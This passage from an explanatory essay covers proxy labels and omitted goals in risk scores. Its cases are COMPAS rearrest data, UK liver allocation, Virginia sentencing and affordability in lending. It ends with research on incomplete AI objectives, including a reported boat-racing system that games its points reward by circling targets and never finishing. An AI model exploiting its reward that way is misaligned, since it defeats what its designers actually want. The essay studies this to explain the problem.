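Here p is the group's rearrest rate, also called its base rate, and v is the share of people scored as higher-risk who are rearrested. If v is the same for two groups but p differs, the groups cannot have both equal false alarm rates and equal miss rates unless everyone scored as higher-risk is rearrested.

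In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second are rearrested. In both groups, the tool flags 60 per cent of those who will be rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested.

- In the first group it catches 30 people, so it must flag 50 in total. The other 20 are false alarms, out of 50 people who were not rearrested, which is 40 per cent.
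- In the second group it catches 12 people and flags 20. The other 8 are false alarms, out of 80 people who were not rearrested, which is 10 per cent.

To equalise the false alarm rates, a court has to either accept a higher miss rate for Black defendants or use different thresholds for the two groups. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County, lowering the false alarm rate for Black defendants to the white level would have raised their miss rate from 28 to about 70 per cent if a higher-risk score still had to mean the same thing for both groups. With different thresholds, a higher-risk label would no longer mean the same thing for both.

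The base rates of 51 and 39 per cent in the table are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica assembled its dataset, which inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error barely changed the false alarm and miss rates, so the dispute remains.

### Both sides counted arrests

The two sides disagreed about which errors matter, but both used arrests to measure reoffending. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years. In its own validation study, Northpointe had counted only arrests that involved fingerprinting and a formal charge. Neither measure could include crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

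Many crimes never lead to an arrest. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some of the people counted as false alarms in Broward County may therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, comparisons of error rates and of calibration can both mislead.

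If 40 of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in the first group and half in the second, the recorded rearrest rates will be 30 and 20 per cent. A score that matches those rates is perfectly calibrated to rearrest, but it rates the first group as one and a half times as risky as the second when the two are equally risky. The records also count 10 reoffenders in the first group and 20 in the second as people who did not reoffend.

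*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces the problem with COMPAS to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues against removing features correlated with race, a remedy critics often want. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate model of arrests will predict more arrests of Black people, and removing features can only hide this by making the model less accurate. She considers the choice of the predicted event the key to racial disparity.

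Unequal rearrest rates do not by themselves prove that police treat groups unequally, because offending rates may also differ. Researchers need data on crimes as well as arrests to separate the two explanations.

### Are arrests for violence a clean measure?

Developers and researchers have long known that drug and traffic arrests depend heavily on where police look. Many therefore prefer to test their tools on arrests for violent crimes, which one study called the least biased measure available. Police have less discretion over arrests for these crimes, and the racial mix of the people arrested roughly matches what victims report in national surveys.

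*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) checked this claim against police records from 16 American states. The records list crimes that police knew about between 2007 and 2016, and they describe the offender even when no one was arrested. The researchers selected about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often an incident led to an arrest.

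| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Someone who has read about over-policing might expect the opposite. For assault and robbery, police arrested white offenders considerably more often than Black offenders.

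Much of this difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of the state's assaults by Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

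Across the 16 states, police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to make arrests less often. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police after years of mistreatment may be less willing to help them. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart with the data, which don't record how hard officers worked on a case and usually don't record whether witnesses cooperated.

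Some gaps remained within individual agencies, so place does not explain everything. A regression that adjusted for the circumstances of each crime gave unstable results. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference was weaker and sometimes reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers warn against reading any single number from such a regression as the effect of race.

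The records also omit crimes that nobody reported. In a 2019 national survey, victims said that only about two in five violent incidents had been reported to the police. Police sometimes arrested the wrong person, and the records list most Hispanic people as white. The 16 states may not represent the rest of the country.

These limits make the exact figures uncertain, but the argument against treating violent arrests as a clean measure of offending does not depend on those figures. The victim surveys show at most that arrests match offending on average. Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40 per cent chance of committing one assault. At the rates at which police in those cities solve assaults, their chances of rearrest are about 10 and 22 per cent. A tool trained on arrests from both cities will underestimate the danger from people like the one in Memphis,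 whatever their race.

Arrest rates also vary by type of crime. Police make an arrest in about a quarter of known rapes and more than half of aggravated assaults, so a tool that predicts arrest for any violent crime will tend to underestimate the risk from sex offenders, as Fogliato and colleagues point out. Racial differences in the risk of arrest vary by crime too. Earlier research found that minorities faced a higher risk of arrest for drug offences, while the records from these states show a lower risk for assault and robbery. Adjusting a violence score on the assumption that all arrest data exaggerate offending by Black people could therefore make it less accurate.

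Tools that predict rearrest also use past arrests as an input, in the form of a person's criminal history. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that courts and prisons in Britain and elsewhere commonly use these predictions, although even the best model is right slightly less than 70 per cent of the time. Many of these tools count as objective because they give the same score to any two people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record. That is fair only if the same record reflects the same behaviour wherever a person lives.

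### When an extra feature makes a score worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is a proxy, adding a feature can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the intended outcome worse. Telling a model where each person lives can therefore make its predictions of crime worse when the label is arrest, even if the aim is to account for arrest records meaning different things in different places.

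Suppose 200 people each have two past arrests. Half live in a neighbourhood where police make an arrest for one offence in two, and half live where police make an arrest for one in four. People in the first neighbourhood have therefore committed about four offences each, and people in the second about eight. Assume that people with more past offences are more likely to reoffend, but not proportionally, so that 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second will commit one new offence.

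| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Will reoffend | 40% | 60% |
| Will be rearrested | 20% | 15% |
| Predicted from past arrests alone | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Predicted from past arrests and neighbourhood | 20% | 15% |

The model predicts rearrest exactly when it includes the neighbourhood, but it ranks the wrong group as more dangerous. If a court detained the 100 people with the highest scores, it would detain everyone from the heavily policed neighbourhood, 40 of whom would have reoffended. Without the neighbourhood, all 200 people have the same score, and a court that detained 100 of them at random would detain about 50 future offenders.

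The theorem measures this damage as a change in average squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and true outcome:

error with the feature − error without it = V − 2C

V is the variance that the new feature adds to the predictions among people who are otherwise alike. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people, and it is positive if the two tend to rise together. In the example, the new predictions lie 2.5 points above and below their average, so V = 2.5² = 6.25. The true rates lie 10 points from their own average, in the opposite direction from the predictions, so C = 2.5 × (−10) = −25. The error rises by V − 2C = 6.25 + 50 = 56.25 squared percentage points.

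If the label were the true outcome, C would equal V and the error would fall by V, so an extra feature could never increase it. This is the usual argument for giving a model all the available data. It holds when there is enough data to estimate the predictions well, even if the label differs from the truth by random noise unrelated to anything else, but it fails when the error in the label is systematic.

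When a single new feature has a linear effect on the predictions, the theorem implies that it should be dropped if, among people who are alike on all the other features, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs. In the example, living in the heavily policed neighbourhood is associated with more rearrests but less reoffending. A feature that has no correlation with the true outcome should also be dropped.

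Dropping a feature reduces error when its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs, but it can also do so when the signs match. Suppose that 64 per cent of people in the heavily policed neighbourhood reoffended, so that 32 per cent were rearrested. Living there would then correlate positively with both reoffending and rearrest, and the model would rank the neighbourhoods correctly. Including the neighbourhood would still raise the squared error by about 38, because the model would predict a gap of 17 points between neighbourhoods when the true gap was 4. If 80 per cent reoffended, including it would reduce the error.

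### What the tests on real data can establish

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and a second on the same data plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who really reoffended, they simulated reoffending many times, each time assuming a different link between district and offending among people of the same age with the same number of arrests.

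The simpler model predicted offending better under the assumption that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. The larger model predicted it better under the assumption that they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The test shows that the choice of model depends on the assumption, but a court cannot use it to determine which assumption is true. A developer can calculate a feature's correlation with the label from the records, but has to estimate its correlation with actual offending from other evidence or by judgement.

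Their second test used data from the care-management study, which includes both cost and health. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Regardless of how many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more of these patients and also more Black patients.

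This is stronger evidence than the simulation of reoffending, because the health measures did not have to be made up to fit an assumption. But the public hospital data is synthetic. Obermeyer's team generated records that resemble the real ones to protect patients, so the result still needs to be confirmed on the original data.

Another option is to keep the feature and model how it affects the label, as *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) does. The example is again diabetes, where people without health insurance are less likely to receive a diagnosis. Adding insurance status to an ordinary regression on diagnoses made predictions of actual diabetes worse, as the theorem would suggest. The paper's model instead treated insurance as affecting how likely a sick person is to be diagnosed. It was well calibrated and predicted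 diabetes better than regressions with or without insurance status.

The method requires knowing how strongly insurance affects diagnosis, which cannot be learned from the diagnoses alone. For diabetes, researchers can measure this by testing a sample of people. A court would need to know how the chance of arrest varies with place and type of crime, including for crimes that nobody reported.

### A rule for choosing a proxy

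These cases suggest a question to ask before training any model: what moves the label besides the intended outcome, and for whom?

| Label | Intended outcome | What else moves the label | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cost | Medical need | Access to care, trust, closer supervision | Lower for Black patients, higher for patients already in the programme |
| Diagnosis of diabetes | Diabetes | Insurance and visits to a doctor | Lower for people who rarely see a doctor |
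| Arrest for assault or robbery | Violent offending | Police effort, witnesses' cooperation, recording practices | Lower in places such as Memphis and Detroit |
| Arrest for a drug offence | Drug offending | Where police patrol | Higher in heavily policed neighbourhoods |

The second half of the question matters because some influences on a label are harmless. If hospitals raised all their prices by 10 per cent, costs would rise but the ranking of patients would stay the same. Cost became a bad proxy because spending differed between equally ill people competing for the same places. A general correlation between the proxy and the intended outcome is only weak evidence that the proxy is safe to use, because cost and health are highly correlated and many of the sickest patients were still missed when cost was used.

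Who is harmed depends on how the decision maker uses the score. A patient whose needs go unrecorded loses a place in a programme, whereas unrecorded crimes lower an offender's risk score, so the offender may go free and the harm falls on future victims. Mayson argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever possible. She expects this to reduce the unequal racial impact of prediction in the short term and to improve the conditions that produce the risk in the long term.

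Collecting more data about the disadvantaged group often doesn't stop a model from discriminating. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, damaged seven datasets to see which defects made models discriminate. Removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data did less harm than researchers usually assume. Changing some of the group's good outcomes to bad ones did much more, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. One of the datasets was the COMPAS records, and the experiment treated rearrest as the true outcome. It therefore showed the effect of adding label bias but did not measure the bias already in the rearrest data.

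Researchers disagree about how often label bias can be repaired. Obermeyer and colleagues call it fixable, and their experiment with the manufacturer supports them. Mayson thinks some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that courts should not use those risks to justify detention. She also thinks courts should not fall back on predicting "any arrest" just because the data are convenient.

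Both positions are reasonable for the cases studied. A hospital can measure a patient's blood pressure regardless of what the insurer has spent, and it can test a few thousand people if testing everyone costs too much. Criminologists have surveys of victims and interviews with young offenders, but these cover particular groups and places and rarely show whether a given defendant went on to commit a crime. Until courts can measure crime more directly, a risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested, and the judge has to decide how well that reflects the likelihood of a crime.

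## Goals left out of the score in liver allocation, sentencing and lending

Even a court that could count every crime, or a hospital that could measure every illness, might use its score badly, because the predicted outcome is seldom the only thing at stake. When a score has an omitted payoff, a cost or benefit that it does not count, the benefit of choosing a particular person has two parts:

total benefit = benefit the score counts + benefit it leaves out

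Leaving part of a goal out of the score does no harm if that part is about equal for everyone, because the order of the candidates stays the same. The order can go wrong when people differ a lot in the omitted part, especially if those who rank low on the scored part have the most to gain on the omitted one. This can happen even when every prediction is correct. The British system for allocating donated livers illustrates this well because both parts are measured in years of life and can be added together.

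### How the Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients

On 31 March 2025, 781 people in the United Kingdom were on the waiting list for a liver, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. Until March 2018, it offered livers to regional transplant centres, which chose among their own patients by need. It then began offering most livers from brain-dead donors through a single national list. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims of the change as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

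When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each compatible patient from two statistical models:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both terms cover only the next five years, so nobody can score more than about 1,826 days. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If the patient's doctors decline, the offer passes to the next patient.

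In a November 2021 methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant describes how its statisticians built the original models. They modelled survival without a transplant using data on 4,827 adults who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, measuring the time until each person died or became too ill to stay on it. They modelled survival with a transplant using data on 3,484 operations from the same years.

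Past treatment makes survival without a transplant hard to model. Most patients get a liver before anyone can learn how long they would have lived without one, and doctors generally treated the sickest first. The statisticians corrected for this by reweighting, much as in the asthma example.

The score does not decide every case. Under the rules in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), emergencies come first, and transplant centres choose who receives livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped. A liver that reaches the ordinary adult list has a 10 per cent chance of going to a separate group, ranked by waiting time. This group includes people with unbearable itching who may not be close to death, so the lottery serves the goal of relieving suffering, which the score leaves out.

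NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. In 2,389 of them (36%), the liver went to a patient selected by the score.

### What a five-year limit leaves out

Suppose two patients are waiting for the same liver. One is 30 and the other is 62, and the models predict their survival perfectly.

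| Years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with the transplant | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Next five years, without it | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Gain that the score counts | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Gain after the fifth year | 29.5 | 7.6 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 | 10 |

The older patient scores about 877 days and the younger one about 183, so the liver goes to the older patient, although the younger one stands to gain three times as many years.

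The first row, survival with a transplant, barely differs between the two patients, and the same is true of real patients. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant. The model therefore predicts about 4.5 years with a new liver for almost everyone. The score subtracts predicted survival without a transplant from this nearly constant number, so it effectively ranks patients by how soon they would die without one. Yet the main argument for replacing the older formula, which measured only the severity of the disease, was that the new one could take survival after the operation into account.

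In 2015, three years before the liver allocation scheme began, a patient group pointed out that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients." Its official feedback, quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, also objected that the proposed score left out how a long wait affects a young person's career and chances of starting a family.

The developers said they set the limit because they had only five years of data. This reason is stronger for survival without a transplant than for survival after one. Few people are still waiting after two years, so long-term data on survival without a transplant are slow to accumulate. Follow-up after a transplant grows with time, and by 2021 people who had received a liver in 2006 had up to 15 years of it.

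The shortage of long-run survival data already affected the five-year predictions. For the 2022 version of the score, the statisticians replaced their own long-run survival curves for the waiting list with curves based on published research and other registries. If outside evidence could fill in years three to five, it could presumably fill in later years too, though with more uncertainty. The lack of data explains why the developers chose a five-year limit, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it a decade later.

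### How younger patients have fared

Younger patients waited longer even under the old system. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, people aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than people over 60. Under the new scheme, the gap grew to 156 days. These averages are unadjusted, and younger patients tend to have different liver diseases, so age alone may not account for the whole gap.

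A 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* came closer to isolating the effect of age. The researchers combined synthetic data with the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients assessed at Scotland's transplant unit, then calculated what the score would predict. The table gives the medians. The severity score is the one hospitals used before 2018.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
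| Severity of liver disease | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the earlier measure, but the older group scored almost twice as high. Nearly all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even though their disease was too mild to qualify for the waiting list. Many younger patients had to become dangerously ill before they could expect one. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not rank patients by age.

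The five-year limit may not be the only thing that disadvantages young patients. Because the limit removes their advantage in survival after a transplant, the ranking depends on the waiting-list model. That model predicts that older people will die about three times as fast as equally ill younger people, and the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have made its predictions inaccurate. If the model overestimates how long young people can wait, the score has an ordinary prediction error in addition to the omitted benefit, and counting more years after the transplant would not correct that error.

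In simulations that NHS Blood and Transplant ran in 2021 on a year of real patients, the version of the score it later adopted gave livers to 37 of the 96 people aged 17 to 29, or 39 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of people in their sixties. This is a large disadvantage for younger patients. But the claim that liver specialist Palak Trivedi, from Birmingham, made to the Financial Times in 2023, that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority however ill they were, seems too strong.

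### Does it make sense to treat the most urgent patient first?

Olive McGowan, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, told the BBC that the scheme has to prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. Some of these researchers helped develop the scheme.

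The later monitoring figures are more mixed. They cover adults who joined the list for a planned transplant.

| Joined the list in the year from March | Died or became too ill within one year | Died or became too ill within two years | Had a transplant within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11% | 14% | 65% |
| 2015 | 10% | 12% | 67% |
| 2018 (scheme begins) | 6% | 9% | 74% |
| 2019 | 8% | 9% | 70% |
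| 2020 | 12% | 14% | 61% |
| 2021 | 9% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 9% | 12% | 60% |

The pandemic disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021, but even among people who joined the list in 2022, the share who died or became too ill within two years was back in the range from before the scheme. In the scheme's favour, a smaller share of patients now gets a liver within a year, which should have pushed deaths above the old level. The score and the national list were introduced on the same day, so a comparison over time cannot separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list, or a better measure of need, produced the early fall in deaths.

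A stronger argument for urgency holds even for someone who cares only about years of life. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but about 70 per cent of people who join the list for a planned transplant receive one within two years, so the 30-year-old in the example would probably get a later liver. Suppose the 62-year-old has a 60 per cent chance of dying before another suitable liver arrives, and the 30-year-old has a 5 per cent chance. Passing over the older patient then loses an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 years of life, while passing over the younger one loses 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 years. The liver should therefore go to the older patient, which is also the result the score gives.

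The answer changes once the younger patient's risk of dying while waiting rises above 20 per cent, because 0.2 × 30 = 6. In this example, the score ranks the two patients correctly as long as the younger one can wait safely. The transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that his younger patients visibly deteriorate while they wait, which reduces the chance that the operation will succeed, and that some die before they get a transplant. How often younger patients deteriorate or die while waiting matters more to the dispute than the lifetime totals do.

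Waiting also harms patients in ways that a count of years of life doesn't measure. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven British patient groups collected accounts from people who had received a liver. One had waited more than three years and spent much of that time too exhausted to do anything but sleep on the sofa. Another could not hold down a job because constant itching made sleep almost impossible. The groups want quality of life to count towards priority, though they concede that it is difficult to compare across diseases. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting for quality of life can push disabled people down the list.

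Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any adjustment in favour of one group will disadvantage another. That is true as long as livers are scarce, but counting only five years of survival also favours some patients over others. The scheme's two aims, preventing deaths on the waiting list and gaining the most years of life, can also conflict. The five-year limit hardly matters if the main aim is to prevent deaths, since patients should then be ranked by need, but if the aim is to gain the most years of life, it leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain.

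### Why cancer patients seldom received offers

The score also had a fault that did not come from an omitted payoff. Narayanan and colleagues report that it predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without cancer. It therefore rated the cancer patients' need as low and rarely selected them during its first three years. The pneumonia models made a similar mistake when they assigned low risk to people with asthma, but the liver score was already in use.

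The statisticians had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Each model looked reasonable on its own, and the problem appeared only when researchers ran the same patient through both.

The developers' choice of registration year made the problem worse. The models included the year a patient joined the list, so the developers had to assign new patients a past year. They chose the earliest in the data, 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer. Cancer patients made up 21 per cent of the simulated waiting list, but the original score ranked them first for only 5 per cent of livers. When NHS Blood and Transplant tried other years and newer data, that share ranged from 2 to 24 per cent.

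The revised score took effect on 4 October 2022. In the simulation, cancer patients received 15 per cent of transplants, compared with the 12 per cent they had actually received. The revision barely changed the estimated number of deaths (48, compared with 49 under the original score) but reduced estimated patient-years from 4,086 to 3,886. The working group called the results good overall and recommended the change, so it was evidently willing to give up some estimated survival for fairer access.

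It did not do the same for the young. The working group noted that more livers would go to older people, because cancer patients are older on average. In the year it simulated, 51 per cent of patients aged 17 to 29 received a transplant, but 39 per cent would have received one under the revised score.

Some doctors defended the way the score originally ranked cancer patients. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and co-authors replied in *The Lancet* that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that their cancer tends to return if they have a transplant early. This could justify a lower priority for some of them, but it does not explain why a patient with cancer should have a longer predicted survival than an otherwise identical patient without it. NHS Blood and Transplant itself concluded that the score gave cancer patients too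 little priority.

### Is the limit still in force?

The five-year limit was still in force in April 2025, when the seven patient groups asked NHS Blood and Transplant to give more weight to later years. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. That month's monitoring report lists two changes to the score, the 2022 revision and the May 2023 removal of a factor for being in hospital, and neither changed the time limit.

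In March 2025, the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to a review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form. At the end of the year, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the reviewers had finished and that work on implementation would follow, but he gave no date for a new score. The record up to January 2026 therefore suggests that the limit still applied while a replacement was being prepared.

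The draft review recommended a score based on need, according to *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The new score would include quality of life and would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients could look up their own scores and appeal. If the final design follows this draft, it may help younger patients, but a score based on need has no term for the decades of life they stand to gain.

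Narayanan and colleagues also suggest that developers could collect better data, or require the ages of recipients to match a distribution that the public considers fair. Another remedy is to delete age from the model, which the essay describes as easier to defend to laypeople but less sound. For the two patients, deleting age might narrow the gap in the counted years, but the 29.5 and 7.6 years after the limit would still not be counted.

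How quickly a scheme is corrected also matters. PSC Support complains that the NHS had still not made some of the changes to the scheme that it had agreed to more than five years earlier. The charity wants transplant centres to keep choosing who receives livers donated after circulatory death until the new system is shown to be fair, because doctors have used that freedom to help patients whom the score ranks low.

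### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia gives judges a risk score for people convicted of certain non-violent crimes, such as theft, fraud and drug offences. The score is meant to identify people who are unlikely to reoffend and can serve their sentence outside prison. Being young raises the score considerably, because young people reoffend more often. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame.

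*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a paper by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac that first appeared in 2019, examines how risk scores affected sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences than before to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This is partly explained by judges continuing to give young defendants lighter sentences despite their high predicted risk. Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time.

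Suppose a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same theft, and the court has one place in a community programme. The 20-year-old has a 40 per cent risk of reoffending and the 45-year-old has a 20 per cent risk, so the score favours the 45-year-old. A judge who thinks the 20-year-old deserves a second chance gives the place to the younger defendant. Anyone who evaluates the judge only by reoffending will count this as a mistake, even though the judge may have known the risks.

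Omitted payoffs can therefore make human decisions look worse than they are. Stevenson and Doleac warn that, for this reason, earlier research may have overestimated how often judges misjudge risk. This objection applies less to the New York bail study, because its researchers checked several other goals.

The findings do not show that Virginia's judges were right to depart from the score. Leniency towards young offenders may lead to more crimes, and the interests of future victims matter too. But deleting age from the score would be a poor solution, because the predictions would become less accurate and nobody would have decided how much youth should count. A legislature could instead keep age in the forecast and state separately how much youth should reduce a sentence. Judges could then see both the risk and the allowance for youth.

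### Loans that are safe for the lender but not for the borrower

In lending, the goal left out of the score is often the borrower's welfare. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders, separates two risks in *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit*, the policy statement behind rules that took effect in November 2018. Credit risk is the risk to the lender that the customer will not repay on time. Affordability is whether the customer can repay without borrowing more, missing other bills or suffering serious financial harm. The rules require lenders to consider both, but a conventional credit score estimates only the first.

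Suppose two people each take out a loan with repayments of £300 a month. After rent, food and other essentials, one has £700 left each month and the other has £250. The second borrower covers the missing £50 first by using a credit card and later by falling behind on the rent. Both repay the loan in full, so the lender records two successes, and a model trained on those records is trained to treat the second borrower's loan as a good outcome.

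Short-term, high-cost "payday" loans provide the best evidence that this happens. In *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (2019), John Gathergood, Benedict Guttman-Kenney and Stefan Hunt compared British applicants whose credit scores fell just above lenders' cut-offs with those just below, who were similar but much less likely to get a loan. The loans brought brief relief and encouraged people to take on more credit. In the following months, borrowers defaulted more often and were more likely to exceed their overdraft limits.

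Lenders had judged these people worth the risk, so the study shows that a lender's approval is not evidence that a loan will help the borrower. It concerns applicants near the cut-off for very expensive loans, before Britain capped their price in 2015, and does not show that ordinary credit does similar harm. In 2014 the payday lender Wonga agreed with the regulator to write off about £220 million owed by some 330,000 customers, after failing to check properly whether people could afford its loans.

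Checking affordability takes time, requires information about income and spending, and can exclude people with irregular earnings who would have managed the repayments. A refused applicant may still need the money and turn to a worse source. A refusal on affordability grounds therefore does not always prevent harm.

Lenders use bank-account data to assess people with little credit history. Because these data show what is left after the bills, they could also help identify people whom a loan would hurt, but only if the lender predicts outcomes such as missed rent or new debts to other lenders. If it uses the data only to improve its forecast of default, it will get better at finding people who repay, including those who do so by going without heating.

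## Why an incomplete objective can do more harm under stronger optimisation

A credit score can only rank the people who apply for a loan, but an AI system that acts on its own can search many possible actions for one that does best on its goal. Developers often build such systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. The reward is usually a proxy objective, a goal that covers only part of what the designers value. A system with more actions to choose from is more likely to find one that earns a high reward by sacrificing something the designers left out of it.

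OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to score highly by circling the same targets, and it never finished the race.

### Why designers leave objectives incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward with a contract between someone who wants a job done and the person who does it. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation, but economists and lawyers have long known that people can rarely write one. Even a simple order for peas at a fixed price leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

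Most of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to AI objectives. Nobody can think of every situation in advance, and covering even the foreseeable ones is expensive. Courts cannot enforce a term if they cannot check whether someone kept it, and developers cannot use a reward that no known technique can teach a system. Contract writers and AI developers also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Scoring tools have gaps for similar reasons. For example, the developers of the liver allocation score attributed its five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

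Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in the way. She will walk around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because she knows that breaking it could cost her money or damage her reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over if it stands on the shortest route.

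Contract theory also suggests that a stronger incentive can lead to worse results. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better than a bonus. For the same reason, a designer who cannot reliably reward a self-driving car for cooperating with other drivers may need to reward it less for speed.

The comparison with workers is limited because workers have their own interests, whereas an AI system starts with whatever goal its designers choose. Any conflict comes from the difference between the goal the designers specified and the one they meant. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade et al., 2025) applies the same comparison to language models, whose rewards often come from human judgements.

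### What happens to the attributes left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the system's objective includes only J < L of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible.

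They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would improve the objective, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so each further point of an attribute uses more of that limit the higher the attribute already is. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and the objective counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

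| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

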